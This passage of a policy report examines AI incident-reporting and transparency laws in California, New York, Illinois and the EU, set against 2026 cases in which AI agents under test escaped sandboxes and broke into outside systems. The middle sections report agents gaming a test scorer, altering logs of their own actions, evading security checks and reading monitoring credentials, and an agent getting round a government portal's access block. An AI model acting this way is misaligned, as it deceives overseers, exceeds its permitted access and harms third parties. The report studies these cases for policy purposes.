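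California's protections cover only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming has only the ordinary whistleblower law. Covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager, but the Act doesn't protect leaks to newspapers. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform their directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

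### Audits in Illinois

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110–0 and the Senate by 52–5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The law largely follows California's and New York's, and its whistleblower protections are similar to California's. It adds an audit requirement, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as part of a broader shift from companies reporting on themselves to outsiders verifying the reports.

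The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

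Most of this resembles a financial audit, including the weakness that the company chooses and pays its auditor. The developer can also make auditors read documents on its premises, and can restrict their note-taking and copying. Auditors check compliance with the part of the Act that deals with frameworks and transparency reports. They could truthfully report that a company had fully followed an inadequate framework. The duty to report incidents is in another part of the Act, so the audit doesn't directly test whether a company has reported everything it should.

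The law doesn't make clear how much of the audit the state will see. One provision gives the state's emergency management agency and attorney general access to a redacted report. Another exempts any unredacted version they hold from public records requests, which implies that they may sometimes hold one. If they don't, the main external check on redactions will be an auditor the developer chose.

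The framework requirement also starts in 2028. The Act sets no delayed start date for transparency or incident reports, so those duties appear to begin in January 2027 with the registration and whistleblower provisions. The state's first annual report is due by January 2029.

### Disclosure to regulators in Europe

The EU AI Act applies to more models than the American laws do. Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. If the model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American figure, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning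 that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission can therefore learn about a large model while the company is still training it, which SB 53 doesn't ensure for officials in California. The European public gets less information, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) calls it a basic difference that California makes companies publish what the EU has them send to regulators. Developers that sign the Code give the Commission's AI Office their full safety frameworks and a detailed report on each model, but they publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Europeans can still read online whatever California makes the same companies publish.

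The Code's deadline for a first incident report depends on the type of harm. A developer has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Signing the Code is voluntary, and in 2025 Meta refused while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that doesn't sign must still find another way to comply with the Act.

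The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate models itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company that turns over $20 billion. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company subject to it.

### Putting SB 53 into practice

Ziosi and her co-authors call California's approach "trust but verify", but SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send, but the law gives it no power to inspect a company, test a model or order an audit. The attorney general can sue over a violation, but must first learn of it. Ziosi and her co-authors want California to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and they warn that the choices officials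 make now will shape for years how the state manages AI risks.

One of those choices is which companies to cover. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the legislature would have to make any change. This process is slower than using the flexible definitions Winter and Bullock wanted, and in the meantime the Act would not cover a capable model that took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

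Officials also have to decide how much detail to expect in a framework. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York's version requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Neither sets a minimum, and a company could probably cover all ten subjects in a few vague pages. If California's attorney general accepted one such framework, other companies would have little reason to write more.

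The office that receives these documents is better known for dealing with earthquakes and wildfires. It has since hired Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, and this should help. Illinois and New York charge large developers for the cost of running their schemes, but SB 53 includes no such fee, so California has to find the money for specialists elsewhere.

### Bills and promises in Washington

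Congress had bills on this in autumn 2026, but in November Ziosi and her co-authors still described the federal government as grappling with the questions that California had begun to answer. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported that four senators proposed a disclosure bill on 24 September: Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, would enforce it. According to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*, their AI Systems Transparency Act would make companies disclose what data their models collect, their safeguards for children and adults, and their measures against misuse and dangerous behaviour. It would cover open and closed models, and companies would have to update their disclosures when they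 released a new model or substantially changed an old one.

This is closer to ordinary users' concerns than the state laws are. A parent could learn what a company says it does to protect children, though a description of safeguards doesn't show how often they fail.

A House bill from Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs would also rely on the FTC. The agency would write rules requiring developers to provide information about training data, computing power and a model's purposes, and to describe their models' precautions for answering risky questions about subjects such as health, elections and hiring, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. Unlike the Senate bill, the House bill would exempt fully open-source models. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the state laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders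 in September for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

All three state laws let officials accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own, if the federal rule is roughly as strict. For Illinois, the federal rule must also require comparable independent audits.

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois, by contrast, will legally require large developers to keep an auditor from 2028.

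Campaigners had objected to this kind of arrangement two weeks earlier, in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute complained that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted mandatory independent audits and binding federal standards, with states free to go further.

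In October the same group proposed that companies should have to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the plan in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, while a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers. The proposal would fill a gap, because existing state laws cover AI's role in research mainly through the confidential summaries of internal deployment risks. Ziosi and her co-authors expect California to need a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

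### What these laws don't collect

None of the three state laws requires developers to publish, or even to give officials, regular data on how people use their models. A transparency report has to list a model's intended uses, but a company can do that before it has any customers. It doesn't have to report the number of users, the share of conversations about medical problems or the tasks that businesses give the model.

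Incident reports cover real events, and California's legislators described them as a way to monitor AI's effects after release. But readers can learn very little about everyday use from a record of rare disasters. The legislators also noted that companies study the effects of their own technology and that access to this information would benefit public trust, but SB 53 contains no general duty to publish those studies.

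The three state laws also don't require developers to disclose evidence about lost jobs, changing work or hiring. The closest provision in SB 53 gives labour organisations three of the 14 seats on a body that would plan a public computing cluster, if the state funds it. None of the three laws requires figures on users' wellbeing, such as how many people show signs of suicidal thinking or unhealthy dependence in their conversations with a model.

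The EU goes slightly further. Its Code includes serious harm to someone's mental health among the incidents a developer may have to report, and the Commission can consider the number of registered users when deciding whether a model below the computing threshold poses systemic risk. But the incident reports go to regulators, and neither provision creates a public set of figures that can be compared from year to year. A separate California law, SB 243 of 2025, provides a small example of such a duty. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots will have to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

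New York could add some reporting duties without passing another law, because the RAISE Act lets its new office consider further reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office could plausibly ask developers how many people use a model, since that affects how much damage a dangerous one could do. Requiring figures on employment or loneliness would be much harder to justify, because the Act's declared purpose is to deal with catastrophic risk.

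## Would the incident-reporting rules have caught the incidents of 2026?

The rules would not have caught most of the incidents. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser) broke into outside organisations' computers while developers were testing the agents. California already required developers to report critical safety incidents, but a state official said the best-known break-in did not qualify as one. Most public information about these cases comes from the developers, the victims and investigators to whom the developers gave access.

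### Who knew what, and when

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. It had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out attacks, and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access, to contain them. The models escaped the sandbox and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

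Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

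OpenAI had earlier warnings. An internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue.

The Medicare case did less damage but took much longer to become public. In June an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia when a government statistics portal blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the block and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

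Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the rest from emails tabled in parliament. OpenAI found the breach in August while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there took almost 36 hours to notice the message. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and the public on 24 September.

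Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. A model from Google's Gemini family also reportedly entered three companies' systems in May.

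| Incident | Date of event | Developer knew | Victim or government heard from developer | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | About 21 July | 16 July (attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI agent and Medicare portal (Australian dates) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | By 30 July | — | 30 July |

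TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the usual figure for the Medicare delay, 84 days. That counts from 18 June, the US date when the agent got in, to 10 September, the Australian date when the email arrived. Using Australian dates for both, the delay was 83 days. OpenAI took about 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to tell the Australian government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second gap to "validating and investigating the facts". The public learned of the breach 14 days after the government did.

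A reporting deadline could have shortened only the 29 days between 12 August and OpenAI's email, because no deadline helps with a breach the developer hasn't noticed. If California's 15-day rule had applied, counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it sent the email. But the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone to tell the victim.

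In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI went public a day after finding the evidence, far faster than the law would have required. The victim had already announced the attack, which probably made it harder for OpenAI to stay silent. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar cases had no victim to announce them. As KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out, other developers' silence didn't mean that nothing had happened to them. Within about a month, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had each disclosed a containment failure. The institute is a government body that tests models, and the American state laws wouldn't cover it because it isn't a frontier developer.

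### What outside investigators added

On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked for the analysis, let the investigators talk to staff, and given them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those agents went on to take part in the attack.

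METR and Redwood's most useful correction concerned the purpose of the attack. OpenAI first reported, as did most of the press, that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce an answer to any of the problems, but couldn't get the automated scorer to accept that they had obtained the answers legitimately. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. They also altered records of their own actions. Tampering with logs is much closer to the deception that American state laws describe than ordinary cheating such as stealing answers is, so the outside investigation changed the facts relevant to whether those laws applied.

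OpenAI's own report, published the same day, disclosed that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. In one case, an agent read the program it was meant to recreate, copied the answer and got credit for finishing. Of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board, 93% came from the hardest 22%. The report left out the prompt OpenAI's researchers had given the agents, which makes it harder to judge how much the instructions encouraged cheating.

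The outside investigation had a narrow scope. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited it to 26 June–13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. METR said the transcripts focused on 7–13 July. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive the security failures were, or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the researchers had done a good job but said their report hardly covered OpenAI's organisational failures.

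METR called the access an excellent precedent for independent investigation. It is a good precedent for learning why models misbehave, but a poor one for learning whether a company was careless, because the company chose the questions. Officials have had to use general legal powers to investigate that second question. California's attorney general opened an investigation, Alabama's subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states told the company to preserve its documents.

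### The injury requirement in American law

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. It is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or copies them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which the law sets at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
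- There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A frontier model deceives its developer, in the circumstances described below.

The word "bodily" excludes stolen data, crashed websites and financial losses under $1 billion, however badly the developer lost control. If a foreign government copied the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would not have to report it unless somebody got hurt.

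None of the break-ins is known to have injured anyone, which leaves the deception clause. It applies only if a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert that developer's "controls or monitoring". The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena (2026), of the research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), applied the clause to the Hugging Face incident in July, before most of the facts were public, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, or might simply have used every available means to solve the task. Outsiders did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The August reports make deception much easier to argue. OpenAI could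 still reply that the agents were fooling a test scorer, which isn't really a control on the model. But the agents also evaded automated security checks and read credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert.

Lawyers and journalists disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED took it to exempt OpenAI's test from reporting. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly. They argue that OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking in a controlled environment and never planned for deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the words "this behavior" better. Under the broader reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost any deception by a model under test.

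Arnold and Llerena considered the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to satisfy. The attack did limited financial damage, and most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential for harm to some degree. The incident arguably met the condition anyway, because catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks by a model, and hundreds of agents had just carried one out without their developer noticing. But a developer that wants to stay silent could easily decide that the condition doesn't apply. More broadly, Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, although reports are supposed to prompt the investigation.

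Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold". He said this 16 days before METR and Redwood reported that the agents had tampered with their logs. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee on privacy and consumer protection, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

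In the Medicare case, the agent got past the Australian government's controls, but nothing published so far indicates that it deceived OpenAI. The clause covers only deception of the developer, so a model can break into other people's computers without triggering it. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the Anthropic and Meta cases either. If a misconfigured test gave Anthropic's models internet access, they may have had no barrier to get around. The Gemini case would also fall outside the law unless the model deceived Google or somebody was hurt.

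State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. SB 1047's reportable incidents included models acting on their own and critical failures of a developer's controls, even if no one was injured. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a catastrophe, so lawyers would still have disputed some of the same points.

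Officials might not have learned much even from a reportable incident. A developer can satisfy SB 53 by giving the date, a "short and plain" description, an explanation of why the incident was reportable and a note on whether the model was in internal use. The law doesn't let the state demand a follow-up report or a technical investigation.

### Europe's "serious incident"

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European Commission's AI Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that it was far from certain that EU rules required this. The report may therefore not show that the rules worked.

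Under the Act, an incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is broader than the American one in one respect, because the model need not be the immediate cause. But legislators wrote the list for finished AI products and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack, and property here seems to mean physical objects.

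The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that treat "serious cybersecurity breaches" connected with a model as serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, does much the same. One of the Commission's examples is a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, which suggests that a model can be the attacker as well as the target. Neither document binds a court or defines how bad a breach must be to count as serious.

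The Act may also not cover every model involved. Its duties apply most clearly to models on the European market, and the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. But LawAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face. LawAI argues that once one released model brings an incident within the Act, the report has to cover every model that played a significant part. This reading is sensible, but it works only because OpenAI happened to release Sol before the breach. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI could have plausibly argued that it didn't have to report the incident to the AI Office.

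In May, OpenAI's agents flooded the code-sharing registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it hasn't said whether it reported the Medicare breach. The case for reporting that breach in Europe is weaker, because an internal model caused it and the harm was in Australia.

### Lowering the threshold

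In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It proposed that developers monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This wording describes the Hugging Face attack well, but it would leave out agents that escaped their sandbox without doing anything to anyone outside, such as those OpenAI's staff noticed in May.

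LawAI wants a list of observable events that developers must report whether or not harm follows. The list includes a model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, and unauthorised access to unreleased weights. All the cases in the table would qualify. The duty would cover any general-purpose model a frontier developer has, including internal and smaller ones. LawAI would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company couldn't avoid reporting them by failing to look for them. The state would have the power to investigate, and could warn other developers with the same weakness.

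In a September executive order, Governor Newsom directed state agencies to work out how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described. The recommendations he released on 18 November include wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would still have to change the law.

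A lower threshold could give the state more reports than it could read if every attempt to get around a control counted as an incident. METR found earlier in 2026 that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and a large developer carries out billions of training and evaluation runs. Other industries have dealt with excessive reporting for decades.

### Car crashes

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles and some driver-assistance systems. The rule covers crashes where the system was on at any point in the preceding 30 seconds. The company doesn't have to decide whether the system was at fault, so if another driver rear-ends a robotaxi at a red light and the damage is large enough, the company has to report the crash.

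NHTSA separates urgent reports from routine ones. Companies originally had one day to report a crash that involved, for example, a death, a hospital visit or an airbag deployment. Since 2025 they have had five. Minor crashes of automated vehicles go into monthly reports, and the 2025 changes exempted those with less than about $1,000 of damage. AI developers could similarly report a break-in at another organisation within days and send a monthly count of contained escapes.

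Companies report mainly because the law can punish them if they don't. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA, the federal auto-safety regulator, left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and another $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. The sums were small for General Motors, but NHTSA could check the reports against video of the crash. California officials would have had no similar evidence for checking a developer's "short and plain" description.

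The figures are public but easy to misread. In the first batch for driver-assistance systems, published in June 2022, Tesla reported 273 of 392 crashes and Honda reported 90. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers may not hear of a crash until a customer complains. The figures also didn't include how many miles each company's cars had driven with the system on, and two companies may report the same crash. NHTSA warns against using the counts to rank manufacturers.

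Counts of AI incidents would depend partly on how hard developers look for them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched its old records, and a developer that never searched would have had no breach to report. Reports would therefore need to include the number of agent runs and describe how the company monitors them.

### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

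The Aviation Safety Reporting System was set up in 1976 to pass on such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew voluntarily report mistakes and dangerous situations. The reports go to NASA, which cannot punish anyone, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. NASA removes names and identifying details, sends alerts about urgent hazards, and puts many of the reports in a public database.

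The FAA doesn't use the reports as evidence against the people who file them. If a pilot breaks a rule inadvertently and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty, provided the pilot hasn't broken another rule in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

In recent years NASA's reporting system has received around 100,000 reports a year, too many for its analysts to study each one in full. NASA acknowledges that the number of reports can't show how common a mistake is, because people choose whether to report and have more reason to do so when they fear a penalty. The system is good at finding hazards that nobody had thought of, but it can't provide a baseline for judging whether a hazard is growing.

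LawAI suggests that Europe consider a safe harbour for AI developers like the one in aviation. A pilot who reports a mistake may keep their licence, but a large developer would have less reason to report, because California's fines are too small for it to care much about avoiding them. Protection from lawsuits would be a stronger incentive, but it would make it harder for victims such as Hugging Face to sue.

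The aviation model seems better suited to individual engineers and to events that haven't yet hurt anyone. It excludes accidents, so the break-in at Hugging Face would be too serious to qualify. The 27 June alert at OpenAI fits better. Staff could have described it to a neutral body without accusing anyone, and other developers running similar tests could have checked their own sandboxes two weeks before the attack.

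## How could public concerns decide what is disclosed?

Under the state laws, a developer may have to report a model that deceives its engineers, but not how many children use its chatbot late at night. Clark's demand for data on child safety would cover such use, but it is too vague to enforce because a company could satisfy it with almost any figure. Someone has to turn the concern into a specific figure that the company publishes on a fixed date.

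### From a worry to a number

The job has six steps. For children's late-night use of chatbots they could run as follows, with thresholds chosen only for illustration:

1. A concern. Parents fear that their children stay up late talking to chatbots.
2. A question that someone can answer. Whether chatbots damage children's sleep is a matter for a long clinical study. How many users under 18 spend at least half an hour with a chatbot between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. on school nights is a matter of looking at the company's records.
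3. An indicator. Each month the company counts the under-18 accounts that did this on four or more school nights, and divides by all the under-18 accounts active that month.
4. A publisher. This should be the company that runs the chatbot, which may have rented the underlying model from someone else. It is in the best position to know its users' ages and local time.
5. A checker. An auditor recalculates the figure from a random sample of the raw records. A yearly survey of teenagers tests whether the records miss many of them.
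6. A level at which someone must act. If the figure passes 10%, or is a quarter higher than in the same month a year earlier, the company has 60 days to explain it and test a remedy, such as locking teenagers' accounts at night by default. If it stays that high for six months, a regulator decides whether to make the remedy compulsory.

Before the data arrive, someone has to set the level used in the last step, or the company will find a reason to call each month's number acceptable.

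OpenAI probably holds most of the data it would need. According to the America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency*, in September 2025 the company introduced parental controls that link accounts and let parents set "quiet hours". But many children won't have linked accounts, and some lie about their age. Suppose a chatbot has a million users under 18, and the company correctly identifies 600,000 of them. If 5% of that group and 15% of the other 400,000 stay up late using it, the company will publish 5% when the true figure is 9%. As its age detection improves, the published figure will rise towards 9% even if no child's habits change, so the company would also have to publish how it estimates age.

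The company could also improve the figure by ending sessions after 29 minutes. The figure can't establish causation either, because a teenager who is already lying awake may turn to a chatbot for company.

### What the polls found

Americans worry about AI's effect on jobs, and recent polls show that a growing share expect losses. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how AI would affect the number of US jobs over the next 20 years. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) puts the share at 79% for the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a faster rise, from 56% expecting fewer job opportunities in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

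Those predictions are about the country, and people are calmer about themselves. In February and March 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults how worried they were that AI could make them lose their job or some of their hours. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 29% were very or somewhat worried, or about 41% excluding people who weren't working.

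The same survey asked what impact AI would have over the next ten years on "mental health and well-being", and negative answers outnumbered positive ones by 48% to 17%. When the centre asked 1,320 adults in June and July about "children's safety online", the split was 61% to 11%. Most of these people were not describing their own experience. Only 10% of the 5,119 adults in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

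The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten adults thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. People readily agree that something is important, so this question probably overstates how much they think about the subject. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use models to harm others. In late 2025, before the summer's break-ins, Anthropic (2026) also found that more Americans worried about criminal use of AI than about AI "going rogue".

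### Claude users and everyone else

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview with a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* lists their concerns. The most common was unreliability, such as invented facts (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Fewer people raised wellbeing and dependency (11.2%), existential risk (6.7%), or harm to children and other vulnerable groups (3%). Claude sorted the answers into these categories, and one person could raise several concerns.

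These volunteers don't represent the public, because they all already used Claude, which only 6% of American adults did in Pew's February survey, and were willing to spend time telling it what they thought of AI. This left out people who avoid AI. The interviewer also asked what people would want from AI if they could wave a magic wand before asking how AI might develop in ways contrary to that vision. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample and the order of its questions may both have made the answers more positive.

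In late 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had the polling firm YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, with answers weighted to match the population. In that survey, 64% worried about job loss, almost three times the share among Claude users. Differences between the two groups explain only part of the gap. Even among Americans who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, while about 25% of the North American Claude users raised jobs or the economy. Much of the rest probably comes from the questions, because YouGov showed people a list of 20 possible harms, whereas the Claude users had to think of their own.

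In one survey, 3% of Claude users brought up harm to children and vulnerable groups, but 61% of Annenberg's respondents expected a bad effect on children's online safety when the question named it. A legislator could cite the first figure to dismiss child safety or the second to make it the top priority. Polls can show that many people care about something, but they are a poor way to rank concerns.

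Volunteers are still useful for finding worries that poll writers hadn't thought of. Nearly 11% of the Claude users complained that AI was too agreeable and encouraged delusions, and slightly more thought it was too restricted. Experience with AI doesn't simply calm people down. Daily users in the national survey worried less than people who never used AI, but a follow-up by Anthropic found that users whose work AI had sped up most were more worried about losing their jobs.

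### Who picks the indicators

A government can't put every concern through six steps, so somebody has to choose which ones to pursue. An open public consultation is cheap, but companies and campaign groups tend to write the most detailed replies. A citizens' assembly gives a representative group of ordinary people time and expert advice before asking for recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion before recommending reform, and voters approved a change in 2018. An assembly on AI could hear how much each possible indicator would cost and how it would affect privacy, then pick ten. The process would be too slow to repeat for every new model.

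*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with what matters to investors. American securities law treats a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to invest. Listed companies must report certain important events within four business days on a public form called the 8-K. Since 2023 the form has had an item for material cyberattacks, and the paper proposes another for AI incidents, such as a model that misprices loans. It also proposes adding a section on AI to companies' annual reports. Companies would monitor measures such as harmful-output rates for unusual departures from their own baselines, then decide whether the change was material.

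Using securities filings has the advantage that the forms, courts and penalties already exist, but companies have a lot of discretion over what they report. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 and had a small language model, GPT-5 nano, judge the tone of the 7,440 with readable text. It labelled 66.6% positive and 18.4% negative. Most filings concerned business matters such as contracts and few dealt with safety, so anyone relying on them would have learned far more about AI deals than about AI failures. However, a positive tone doesn't prove that a company hid a problem, and smaller companies dominate the sample (Amazon filed only 14).

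OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when Strauss and colleagues wrote, so they didn't have to file public reports. Strauss and colleagues propose reversing parts of the 2012 JOBS Act, which raised from 500 to 2,000 the number of shareholders at which a company must register. That would be a large change to securities law for the narrow purpose of learning about chatbots.

The state laws rely on expert judgement of severity, which is why they concentrate on catastrophes. Experts can identify dangers that are too rare or technical for most people to ask about. The dangers they identify depend on which experts you consult, because a child psychiatrist and a specialist in biological weapons would write different lists. AI experts also tend to be more hopeful about AI than the public. The Next Web (2026) cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 56% of them expected AI to have a positive impact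 on the US over 20 years, compared with 17% of the general public.

The three methods would probably treat these events differently:

| Event | Public demand | Investors' test | Experts on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| More children use a chatbot late at night | Publish | Leave out, unless lawsuits or new rules threaten revenue | Leave out |
| An unreleased model escapes a test and does no damage | Perhaps, as part of a general wish for human control | Leave out | Report |
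| Business customers lose service for a day | Leave out | Publish | Leave out |

Investors and parents might read the same number in opposite ways. Strauss and colleagues include time spent on a platform among the figures that companies should watch, and shareholders would normally welcome a rise in it. Late-night use by children concerns shareholders only when it costs the company money, after the children have already been losing sleep for some time.

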